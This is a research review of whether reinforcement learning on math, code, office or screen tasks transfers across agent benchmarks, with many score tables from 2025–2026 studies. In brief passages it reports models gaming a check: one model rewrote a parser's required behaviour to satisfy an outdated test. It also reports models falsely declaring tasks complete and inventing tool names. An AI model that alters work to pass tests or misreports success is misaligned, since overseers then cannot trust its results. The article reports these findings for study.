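Two of the "before" scores, for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, came from other organisations' tests of the same model. When Surge ran the original model on DeepSWE, it scored 26.5% instead of 31.0%, so using the outside score made the reported gain 4.5 points smaller. Surge didn't run the original model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the outside score could have made that gain larger or smaller.

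The reward gave partial credit but punished damage:

R = (share of new requirements' checks passed) × (1 if all existing behaviour still works, otherwise 0)

An attempt that passes three of the 12 new checks earns 0.25, but any attempt that breaks an existing test earns nothing, even if it passes all 12. Partial credit also means fewer groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. The model learns nothing from such groups. If rewards are pass or fail and each attempt succeeds with probability q, all eight attempts in a group get the same reward with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸. That is 43% for tasks the model solves 10% of the time and 66% for tasks it solves 5% of the time.

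The original model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses. The median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one task with 20 requirements, the original model wrote nearly everything correctly but put two functions in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model followed the instructions on where to put them. In another task, the trained model had to write a decompressor with no reference program to compare against, so it first wrote a compressor to produce test files. Its median DeepSWE run took 98 steps, down from 150 before training.

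The researchers conclude that the model learned a way of finishing work rather than new knowledge about software. The near misses support this. The examples are weaker evidence, because the researchers mainly read runs on tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards. That selection will make the trained model look more careful. All six benchmarks also test coding, mostly in formats like those of the training tasks, so the results show transfer only to similar tasks.

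### From office work to coding

A second Surge study covers a longer distance. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, files and web browsing. A successful run usually took 30 to 40 turns. None of the tasks was a software-engineering task, yet the model improved at those too:

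| Test | Gain (points) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | 17.5 | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | 9.6 | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-bench | 5.3 | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL v4 | 3.5 | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 5.8 | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 2.8 | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The SWE-bench Pro result is the most interesting. The benchmark has 731 issues, so the difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and chance in the test is unlikely to explain it. The Terminal-Bench gain is only two or three tasks. Toolathlon, a set of long tasks across many applications, is a less demanding test of transfer than it appears, because the training tasks were inspired by it and reused some of its tools.

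To explain the result, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* that long tasks of any kind require an agent to choose sensible intermediate goals, keep track of what it has found, remember the original requirements while fixing a local problem, and check the outcome. In one software task, the instructions required a parser to preserve certain control characters. The original model's code did so at first, but the model then changed it to pass an old test that expected the previous behaviour. The trained model identified the test as outdated.

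The same pattern appears across all 731 pairs of runs. The share of runs in which the model used a standard test program rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines it added fell from about 416 to 112. It read about as much of each project as before but repeated itself less. Ritchie and colleagues call the link between long tasks and these habits a hypothesis because they didn't compare long tasks with short ones.

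Imitation is another possible explanation. Before RL, the model learned from 3,000 successful runs by Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model, and may have picked up good habits from them. Mehta and colleagues did not design the study to separate the effects of the two stages. In an earlier account of the same project, Surge AI reports that after SFT alone, the model often gathered the right evidence but failed to write the file the task required, and that RL corrected this. That suggests RL mattered, at least for office work.

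The reward may explain some of this improvement. A run that met none of the task's criteria could still earn 0.40 out of 1 for making six tool calls, using more than three different tools and finishing normally. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this partial credit encouraged the model to attempt and complete tasks, and they did not train a version without it. The reward did not directly encourage testing or careful choice of goals.

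The office tasks also overlapped with coding. Some involved work in a command shell, and Surge AI's own account mentions the models drafting scripts to process files, although it stresses that none of the tasks involved coding. An agent that learns to inspect folders, run commands and check the output has practised much of what a software agent does.

Performance fell when the researchers continued RL for a second and third pass through the same 363 tasks, and they attribute the drop to overfitting. The model also got slightly worse at the part of BFCL that tests for hallucination. This resembles, on a smaller scale, the tool hallucination that Yin and colleagues found after RL on tasks that always came with suitable tools.

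### From one imaginary company to other work

Surge's third study, *EnterpriseGym CORECRAFT*, used a single, detailed environment. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) simulated an online shop for computer parts, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. They trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, to handle support requests. A language model graded each response against expert-written criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

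After one pass through the tasks, the pass rate on held-out requests rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Scores also rose outside the simulated shop, by 7.4 points on τ²-bench's retail tasks, by 4.5 and 2.0 on two parts of BFCL, and by just over six on Toolathlon. The retail gain is the least surprising, since both settings involve customer service for a shop. It is also uncertain, because it amounts to about eight more successes on 114 tasks.

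Toolathlon provides better evidence, because Mehta and colleagues ran all 108 tasks three times. After training, the share of tasks the model completed in all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%, while the share it completed at least once rose less, from 29.6% to 35.2%. The training seems to have made the model more consistent as well as more capable. The trained model also took more turns per task, 33 compared with 28, whereas in the coding study, training shortened the runs.

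The researchers credit the realism and variety of their environment, but they have no experiment to support this. They didn't train the model on a simpler or less realistic version of the shop, which might have worked nearly as well.

### An independent test with smaller gains

Researchers at Fudan University and the Chinese company Meituan, who used public environments, found much less transfer. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments and tested them in all five. WebShop is a simulated online store, SearchQA requires a search engine, TextCraft involves crafting items as in the game Minecraft, ALFWorld is a text-based household, and BabyAI is a grid world. These are the scores for the larger model:

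| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The model gained an average of 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in the other four. The effect on other environments varied widely. Training elsewhere raised the BabyAI score by about 11 points, but it did not improve the SearchQA score and slightly lowered the ALFWorld score.

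Xi and colleagues looked at individual runs to find out why. Training on SearchQA helped with WebShop because both require good search queries. The original model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box, while the trained one searched for the key details. Training on BabyAI, however, cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the model came to rely on that list. It often failed to produce a valid action in WebShop, which didn't provide one.

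This problem has more to do with the interface than with reasoning, and it occurred in a model trained entirely by acting in an environment. A model trained only on written math is even less likely to learn which actions are valid in a new environment.

Training in several environments worked much better than relying on transfer. A model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than one trained on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score barely changed. Training in all five environments one after another gave roughly the same results as mixing them.

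### Comparing agent practice with math practice

The studies differ in many ways, but one can set the average gain on the practised tasks against the average gain elsewhere:

| Training | Model size (parameters) | Gain on the same kind of task | Average gain on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 122 billion | 17.5 points | 5.4 points |
| Simulated shop | 357 billion | 11.4 points | 5.0 points |
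| One of five environments | 7 billion | 41.5 points | 3.4 points |
| One of five environments | 3 billion | 50.7 points | 3.3 points |

Surge's larger relative gains might come from better tasks, larger models or more varied training. They might also come from the choice of tests, since Surge picked benchmarks that resemble its training tasks in some respects, while Xi and colleagues tested every combination of five rather different environments. A model that already works fairly well as an agent may also transfer newly learned behavior to new environments more easily.

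Training on agent tasks therefore tends to add three to five points in other settings. By comparison, math and code RL added an average of 1.8 points to agentless repair in Nemotron-Cascade, and math RL with a Python tool lowered rStar2-Agent's function-calling score by 2.3 points. The comparison is loose because the tests and models differ. But written math problems involve no tools or environment, so they are unlikely to regularly help an agent more than agent practice in another setting.

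### From software repair back to math

Transfer can also run in the other direction, from agent tasks to math and code. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 only on software repair. The model was given a bug report and the relevant files, and wrote a patch in one turn. It received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how closely the patch's text matched the human-written one, or −1 if the answer was badly formatted. In an agentless pipeline with 500 candidate patches per issue, the trained model resolved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

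The trained model's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, even though the RL included no math. Much of that gain came from formatting. The benchmark's prompt asked for the answer in a particular form, which the original model often didn't use. When Wei and colleagues also accepted boxed answers, the original model scored 70.9% and the trained model still scored 73.7%, so the gain shrank from 10.5 points to 2.8.

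The improvement was larger on CRUXEval, where the score for predicting a short program's output rose from 61.9% to 75.5%. But a copy of the model trained with SFT on coding data reached 75.1%, so RL wasn't essential to that gain. The RL-trained model did no better than before at writing code that uses unfamiliar libraries, and its general knowledge hardly changed. Training on software repair seems to have helped most with following a program's logic, which repair exercises directly, and only a little with math.

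## Does reasoning training help a model operate a computer through its screen?

Reasoning training seems to help a model plan computer tasks. It does little to help the model find where to click, and it may make small models worse at this. The best-documented computer-use agents of 2025 were also trained extensively on screen use, so their scores don't show the effect of reasoning training alone.

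### What the screen adds

A computer-use agent has to give a button's coordinates to click it in a screenshot. Matching an instruction like "click Save" to a spot on the screen is called grounding. RL on math and code gives a model no practice at grounding, because those problems contain no screenshots.

The tasks also require long sequences of small actions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, recorded people completing 22,625 tasks on their own computers, which averaged 18.6 steps each. A single mistake can make the whole task fail. Some of their agents changed the right setting but failed because they did not click "Save".

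Reasoning could plausibly help an agent choose an efficient route, such as reopening a closed browser tab with one keyboard shortcut instead of many clicks through the history menu. It could also help the agent notice that a click had no effect and try something else. But if the agent chooses the right button and clicks beside it, the problem is vision, and more planning won't fix that. Desktop layout can matter too. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) reports that the company moved the dock, the bar of application icons, from the left of the screen to the right because its agent performed better that way.

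### From GPT-4o to o3 in Operator

That agent was the Computer-Using Agent (CUA), which OpenAI released in January 2025 to power Operator, a service that does tasks in a web browser. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes it as combining GPT-4o's vision with reasoning learned through RL. CUA reasons in text before each action.

OpenAI's CUA completed 38.1% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld, compared with 22.0% for the best earlier agent and 72.4% for people. On WebArena, which uses self-hosted copies of shops, forums and other websites, it scored 58.1%, compared with 36.2% for the best earlier agent of the same general kind and 57.1% for the best agent built for browsing. OpenAI trained CUA both to reason and to operate screens, and published no version without the reasoning, so these results don't show which part of the training mattered.

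OpenAI's own trials suggest that familiarity with an interface mattered. CUA found a suitable concert hall on a booking site in eight of ten attempts when the prompt gave exact hours and pointed to the site's filters, but in only three of ten without those hints. It completed a formatting task in an online text editor in four of ten attempts. OpenAI attributes such failures to interfaces that rarely appeared in the model's training.

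In May 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates Operator to o3* (2025), the OSWorld score rose from 38.1% to 42.9% and the WebArena score reached 62.9%. On the question-answering test GAIA, the score rose from 12.3% to 62.2%. Switching to a much stronger reasoning model therefore greatly improved performance on hard questions but apparently improved desktop operation only slightly.

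The true desktop gain could be smaller or larger than the measured 4.8 points. With 369 tasks, a difference of that size has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so chance could explain it. But OpenAI warned that its automatic grading had limitations and that the real gain might be closer to 20 points. Reasoning was also not the only change, since OpenAI trained this version of o3 specifically to operate computer interfaces, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator Agent gets o3 upgrade for more precise browser control*.

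ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) compares models, including o1, o3 and GPT-4o, on six classic video games. In 2048, a number puzzle with no time pressure, o1 averaged 128 and GPT-4o 70. o1 scored slightly lower than GPT-4o in Tetris, and both scored zero in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. o3 matched o1 in 2048 and beat both models in Tetris and Sokoban. These results fit the idea that reasoning helps with planning on a screen, but the games' test program can help models with vision and memory, and playing 2048 is very different from using a spreadsheet.

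### Planning and pointing

A more direct way to separate the two skills is to give them to different models. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025) introduced Jedi, a set of 4 million training examples for grounding, and models trained on it. A general model decides what to do, and a Jedi model finds where to click. The paper's first version reports that this raised a general model's OSWorld score from 5% to 27%. The published version reports a rise from 23% to 51%, and Codesota's *JEDI-7B with o3 planner* lists o3 as the planner for the 51% result.

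The 23% was therefore presumably o3's score when working alone. If so, o3 could plan many tasks that it couldn't carry out, and better pointing more than doubled its score. The planner mattered too, since o3 paired with a Jedi model scored 24 points more than the earlier pair, which also used a Jedi model for the clicks. Some of that difference could come from changes to the benchmark or to the grounding model between the two versions of the paper.

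However, locating things on a screen is of little use to a model that can't plan. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a vision model from Alibaba, located things on ordinary screenshots about as well as two smaller models that Wang and colleagues trained for OpenCUA, and did better on high-resolution screenshots. But it completed only 3.9% of OSWorld tasks, while the smaller models completed 19.9% and 23.0%. The smaller models had also learned how to work through a task on a computer.

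### The same models with and without reasoning

Alibaba's next family of vision models provides a better test of reasoning itself. The company released each size of Qwen3-VL in both a thinking and a non-thinking (instruct) version. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for both on OSWorld and on ScreenSpot Pro, which tests grounding on high-resolution screenshots of professional software:

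| Model size (parameters) | OSWorld, thinking | OSWorld, instruct | ScreenSpot Pro, thinking | ScreenSpot Pro, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 billion | 38.1 | 31.6 | 61.8 | 62.0 |
| 32 billion | 41.0 | 32.6 | 57.1 | 57.9 |
| 30 billion | 30.6 | 30.3 | 57.3 | 60.5 |
| 8 billion | 33.9 | 33.9 | 46.6 | 54.6 |
| 4 billion | 31.4 | 26.2 | 49.2 | 59.5 |
| 2 billion | 19.0 | 17.0 | 32.2 | 48.5 |

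On complete tasks, the thinking version did as well or better at every size, with an average lead of 3.7 points. On grounding, or finding things on the screen, it did worse at every size, by an average of 6.5 points. That loss was negligible in the two largest models and 16 points in the smallest. These results are what one would expect if the thinking versions' advantage on complete tasks came from planning and recovery.

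The thinking versions' lead on OSWorld is only moderately reliable. For a single run of each model, chance could easily explain every difference except the 8.4 points at 32 billion parameters. The average over six sizes is stronger evidence, and the thinking versions also led by an average of four points on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated phone.

It is much harder to attribute the lead to math training. Both versions learned from examples of operating screens, and the RL for these models covered grounding and visual puzzles as well as math, code and logic. The size of the improvement in math is also a poor guide to the improvement in computer use. On MathVision, a set of math problems with pictures, the 8-billion-parameter thinking model beat its instruct version by 8.8 points, but the two were level on OSWorld. The 32-billion-parameter thinking model had a smaller advantage in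 math, 6.8 points, but the largest advantage on OSWorld.

### What practice on screens adds

In 2025, OpenCUA showed that imitation alone could produce a large gain. Wang and colleagues used SFT on human demonstrations, grounding examples and general data to raise Qwen2.5-VL-72B's completion rate on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, from 5.0% to 45.0%. They used no RL of their own, but the training data included 8,000 runs by an agent that combined o3 with Jedi, so the model may have acquired some of o3's reasoning through distillation.

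Reasoning was an important part of the examples. When the researchers trained a smaller model on about 27,000 recordings containing only screenshots and actions, it completed 4.4% of OSWorld. For their full method, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a thought for each step, covering what had changed on the screen, whether the last action had worked and what to do next. They did not train the model to copy mistaken steps, but Claude could point out and correct a mistake in the next step's thought. With the same number of recordings, the model trained with the full method completed 18.5%. The full method also changed other things, such as how many earlier screenshots the model saw, so the added reasoning may not explain the whole 14-point gain.

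A model can learn this kind of reasoning about screens without any math. Wang and colleagues also trained their agents on general data unrelated to operating a computer, including mathematical reasoning, and found that this improved the agents. But the general data also covered instruction following, long documents and questions about images, so the result doesn't show that the math helped.

ByteDance took the opposite route with UI-TARS-2 and started from a model that could already reason, Seed-thinking-1.6, reusing all of its post-training data. The company then added further pretraining on tutorials and recordings, SFT in which people corrected the agent while it worked, and agentic RL, mostly on browser tasks. These are the scores before and after the RL:

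| Test | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (tasks on real websites) | 83.7 | 88.2 |
| OSWorld | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| AndroidWorld | 64.6 | 73.3 |

The model improved on desktops and phones even though most of its RL was in a browser. Chance could explain each of these small gains, but it is less likely to explain all three. ByteDance also reports "substantial transfer" from general-purpose RL to agent tasks in each round of training. This directly supports the idea that reasoning training helps computer use, but the report gives no figures for this transfer and doesn't say how much of the general RL was math or code.

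The model's thinking became shorter during RL on screen tasks. ByteDance suggests that progress on these tasks comes mainly from interacting with the computer, so a model that can already predict the right click gains nothing from thinking it over. In games, the model's thinking grew longer each time it reached a harder level, then shrank as it got used to that level. Long reasoning seems to help when a situation is new and to be mostly wasteful once the agent knows what to do, which also fits the overthinking seen in some software agents.

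UI-TARS-2 and OpenCUA scored similarly on OSWorld, at 47.5% and 45.0%, although only one started from a reasoning model. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different versions of the benchmark. CUA scored 38.1% on the original version and 31.4% on OSWorld-Verified, though those two tests may have differed in other ways too.

### Screens or tools

Some tasks are easier without the screen. On BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions, UI-TARS-2 answered 7.0% of them correctly by operating a browser visually and 29.6% when it could also use a terminal and other tools. The ordinary o3, which ByteDance's table marks as unable to do OSWorld, answered 49.7%.

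An agent that has both options must decide which to use. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, tested the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on 309 desktop tasks, first with the screen alone and then with the screen plus a library of 120 tools for common applications. They ran each condition five times:

| Model | Screen only | Screen and tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
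| Thinking | 30.5% | 34.5% | +4.0 |
| Instruct | 25.4% | 19.5% | −5.9 |

The same tools helped the thinking version and harmed the non-thinking one. Without tools, the thinking version was also five points ahead in Fan and colleagues' test, whereas the two scored the same in Alibaba's. Fan and colleagues' result is more reliable, at least for their tasks and scaffold, because they repeated their runs.

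The researchers link the result to how the models handled the choice. With tools available, the instruct version wrongly declared success on 33.0% of tasks and the thinking version on 21.7%. The instruct version also made up 97 tool names, but these errors came from just two tasks, so they caused very little of the damage. Neither model used the tools much. The thinking version called a tool in 55 tasks, or 24% of those where one could have helped, and the instruct version did so in 32 tasks.

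Much of the change came in applications where the models never called a tool. Fan and colleagues' scores for each application imply that, over the five runs, the thinking version succeeded 62 more times with tools available than without, and that 28 of those extra successes were in four applications where it made no tool calls. The researchers attribute the changes in those four applications to the altered prompt and to chance. About three quarters of the instruct version's losses were also in applications where it called no tools. The experiment may therefore measure how well each model copes with a long list of tools in its instructions as much as how well it uses them.

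Fan and colleagues warn that the two checkpoints differ in more than the reasoning trace, so they treat the result as an association and don't claim that reasoning caused it. They suggest repeating the test on a single model with its thinking switched on and off.

The study also tested whether RL could teach the model to make better choices. With a bonus for calling tools, the model used them in 33% of spreadsheet tasks, up from 3%, but it solved no more of the held-out tasks. Nearly all the calls ran without an error, but none of its 23 attempts at a pattern-based find-and-replace or its 16 file conversions had the intended effect. Some tools returned a success message even when they had changed nothing.

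In another run, the researchers rewarded only completed tasks. Success on the 74 training tasks rose from 55.8% to 72.9%, but the change on the other 235 tasks was small enough to be noise. Training on some screen tasks therefore doesn't automatically improve performance on others. ByteDance got better results across devices, but with a much larger model and far more varied training.

### Where the scores stand in late 2026

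Newer models have since passed all of these 2025 scores. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4% in August 2026. Both worked from the screen alone, without writing code to control the computer, and each score comes from a single run. The top agent system on the full leaderboard reached 90.2%. People scored 72.4% on the original OSWorld, so the best agents have probably passed that level, although the corrected tasks in OSWorld-Verified make the comparison inexact. The benchmark's successor, OSWorld 2.0, has longer workflows and gives partial credit for reaching checkpoints, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*.

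The official results class both Claude models as general models rather than ones specialised for screens, so a developer evidently no longer needs a separate computer-use model to get a high score. But a general model can have had any amount of training on screens, and the leaderboard doesn't show how models were trained. In 2025, OpenAI attributed its results to a mixture of vision, reasoning through RL and training on interfaces, but didn't say how much each contributed.

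The leading systems are also moving away from using the screen alone. *OpenGCUA* (2026), an open project to build computer-use agents, notes that OpenAI strongly emphasized computer use in its release of GPT-6 Astra. It treats Astra's system as an example of a broader kind of agent that chooses how to use the computer, and calls the design of such systems an open question. Grounding matters less for these agents when code can do the job, while choosing between code and the screen matters more.

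## Across current models, does strength in math predict strength as an agent?

Across all language models, better math performance usually goes with better performance as an agent. Among the best models of late 2026, the correlation is much weaker, and a model with a record math score may not have the top score in software engineering. We can't tell from either pattern whether math training makes better agents, because developers change many things about a model at once.

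### How much do benchmarks have in common?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 means the opposite order. Epoch AI reports 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, though its methods note gives those two figures the other way round. Either way, rankings agreed about as well across categories as within them.

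Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, uses principal component analysis (PCA). The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first.

With only two tests, one can calculate the principal components by hand. If both tests have the same spread and their correlation is r, the first component is in effect a model's average score and explains (1 + r)/2 of the variance. The second is the gap between its two scores and explains the remaining (1 − r)/2. For a correlation of 0.7, these shares are 85% and 15%.

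In Epoch's data, the first component, which Epoch calls "general capability", explains about half of the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even: 0.28 for a mock version of the AIME math competition, 0.25 for the easier tiers of FrontierMath (a set of very hard math problems), and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. A model that scores well on one of these tests therefore tends to score well on the others.

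Other studies find a larger common component, but its share depends on which tests and models they include. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five tests of knowledge, math and short programming tasks, none of which involves an agent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, using factor analysis, a method related to PCA. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because factor analysis gives each benchmark its own error term and PCA does not (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026).

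### The Claude component

Epoch's second component is more relevant to agents. It gives large positive weights to The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates office work, and to two computer-use tests, OSUniverse (0.37) and OSWorld (0.35). Its large negative weights are on two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). Epoch's author first read this as "good at agentic tasks" but bad at vision and perhaps math, until a colleague pointed out that the pattern described Claude. Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on the component, and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest.

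The method makes some trade-off inevitable, whether or not it is this apparent one between math and agentic skill. Since every weight in the first component is positive, any component uncorrelated with it must mix positive and negative weights. In the two-test example, the second component is always the gap between the scores, even if their correlation is 0.99. It is informative that difficult math ended up on the opposite side from computer use, but this result is uncertain because Epoch describes the component as only borderline significant and filled in missing scores using the five most similar models.

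The component also does not separate models with reasoning training from models without it. The bottom five include two reasoning models, GPT-5 and o4-mini, and two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

Epoch uses the result to compare two possible explanations of general capability. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them only because developers work on each one. Math training should improve agents a lot in the deep world and only a little in the contingent one. Epoch takes the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced math.

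Later data only partly fit that reading. Epoch AI now calculates separate math and software-engineering versions of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's software advantage has persisted through most generations. But the math gap may be closing, since the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

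OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 overall, a record 170 in math and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall (164) but higher in software engineering (167). Yet Astra is also very good at operating a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Advanced math and computer use pulled in opposite directions in the 2025 data, but one model can evidently be excellent at both.

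### Do the skills grow at the same rate?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares progress on nine benchmarks by converting scores into 50% time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed that difficulty increases with length as it does in its own software tasks. On that assumption, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, so a model that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on about 35% of two-hour tasks.

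In early 2025, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on math contests, software tasks and science questions. These horizons were doubling every two to six months, including about every three months on the mock AIME and every four on METR's software tasks. On OSWorld and WebArena, which test computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. If computer-use horizons are 50 times shorter, they need between five and six doublings to reach software's early-2025 level. At four months per doubling, that takes almost two years, which matches METR's estimate of the lag.

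The similar growth rates can't show that one ability drives all three, because METR fitted each benchmark's trend only to models that set a new record on it. The trends in math and computer use could look alike even if one company held the records in math and another held them in computer use. Self-driving improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

The gap in levels is also hard to interpret. METR had to estimate how long people take on AIME questions, and it lengthened the estimate for questions that few people solve. For example, a 24-minute question that one person in ten gets right counts as four hours. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks, which math practice would not fix.

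METR has since updated its software figures but not its view of the other domains. METR (2026) still found a doubling time of 196 days for software from 2019 to 2025, which is longer than the recent doubling time of four months because it includes the slower early years. METR's current page on time horizons describes its cross-domain results as similar exponential trends at different levels.

### An example from late 2026

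Using a single evaluator helps when comparing individual models, because different organisations use different scaffolds and settings. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing company, introduced a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. The closest of these to a test of mathematical reasoning is CritPt v2, a set of 40 research-level physics questions that models can run Python code to answer. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific research tasks for an agent working in a terminal. In FrontierCode 2.0, agents must make 132 changes to real software projects, and each change is graded on whether a maintainer would accept it.

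The table shows the scores the company announced and FrontierCode scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon from Yang Liang's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). A dash means neither source gives a score.

| Model | CritPt v2 | Terminal-Bench-Science | FrontierCode 2.0 | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 59 | 46 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72 | 63 | 42 | 57 |
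| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69 | 58 | – | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 25.7 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45 | 34 | 25.5 | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 20 | – | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | 13 | 28 | 32 |

Four models have scores on both CritPt and Terminal-Bench-Science. If d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests and n is the number of models, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

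Astra ranks first and Kimi last on both tests, while Sol and Opus swap second and third place. The squared differences in rank sum to 2, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. This correlation is high, but with only four models, random rankings would correlate at least this strongly one time in six.

Using a different terminal benchmark changes the correlation for the same four models from strongly positive to negative. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* describes 66 difficult terminal tasks in areas such as software, security and media. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on it, higher than every other model the company had tested, although it had the lowest CritPt score of the four. The rank correlation between the two tests is therefore at most −0.2, which it would reach only if the other three models were in the same order on both.

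Some models' results also vary so much across agentic tests that no single math score could predict them all. Kimi was best at Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scored only 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, and on FrontierCode it was slightly behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has a much lower overall score. Gemini 4 Argon led AutomationBench-AA, a test of knowledge work, with 78%, but scored far below Opus and Astra on FrontierCode.

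Software engineering is the most common exception to the pattern. Astra beat Opus by 11 points on CritPt but trailed it by four on FrontierCode. The leaderboards on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page include 60 coding tasks that require judgement about unfamiliar systems. Opus scored 45.6% on these, Sol 33.9% and Astra 31.1%, the reverse of their order on CritPt. The small difference between Sol and Astra could easily be due to chance.

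### The November models

Newer releases are similarly uneven. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, placing second to Claude Fable 5.2, but no higher on a separate index of coding agents. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Intelligence Index but three points lower on the coding agent index.

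This comparison is somewhat better than comparing rival companies' models, because each new model probably shares a lot with its predecessor. But the general index includes agent tasks as well as reasoning, so the five points don't measure improvement in math. Sol's loss came mostly from a test of answering questions about code, on which it left out important facts more often than its predecessor had. That may reflect how it writes answers more than how well it reasons.

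*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) also ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but described it as bad at software engineering. The benchmark has 206 tasks across 11 fields, from chip design to law. Each field has only about 19 tasks on average, so the result in any one field is rather noisy.

Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6.2 models also led on different science tests in November. Fable was ahead on CritPt and on HLE-Diamond, a test of reasoning and knowledge, while the GPT-6.2 models led on Terminal-Bench-Science, where the model has to carry out the research tasks itself.

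Scores also depend on how much a model thinks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the October index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest. That 23-point difference is almost as large as the difference between Opus and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A correlation across models run at different settings would partly reflect how long each was allowed to think.

### Why a high correlation doesn't show transfer

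A richer company can afford a larger model, better pretraining data and more RL of every kind. All of these can raise both math and agent scores, even if training on one has no effect on the other. Suppose that a developer's resources account for 73% of the variation in its models' math scores and 73% of the variation in their agent scores, and that the remaining variation in one is unrelated to that in the other. Even without transfer, the two scores would then have a correlation of 0.73, about the same as Epoch's median.

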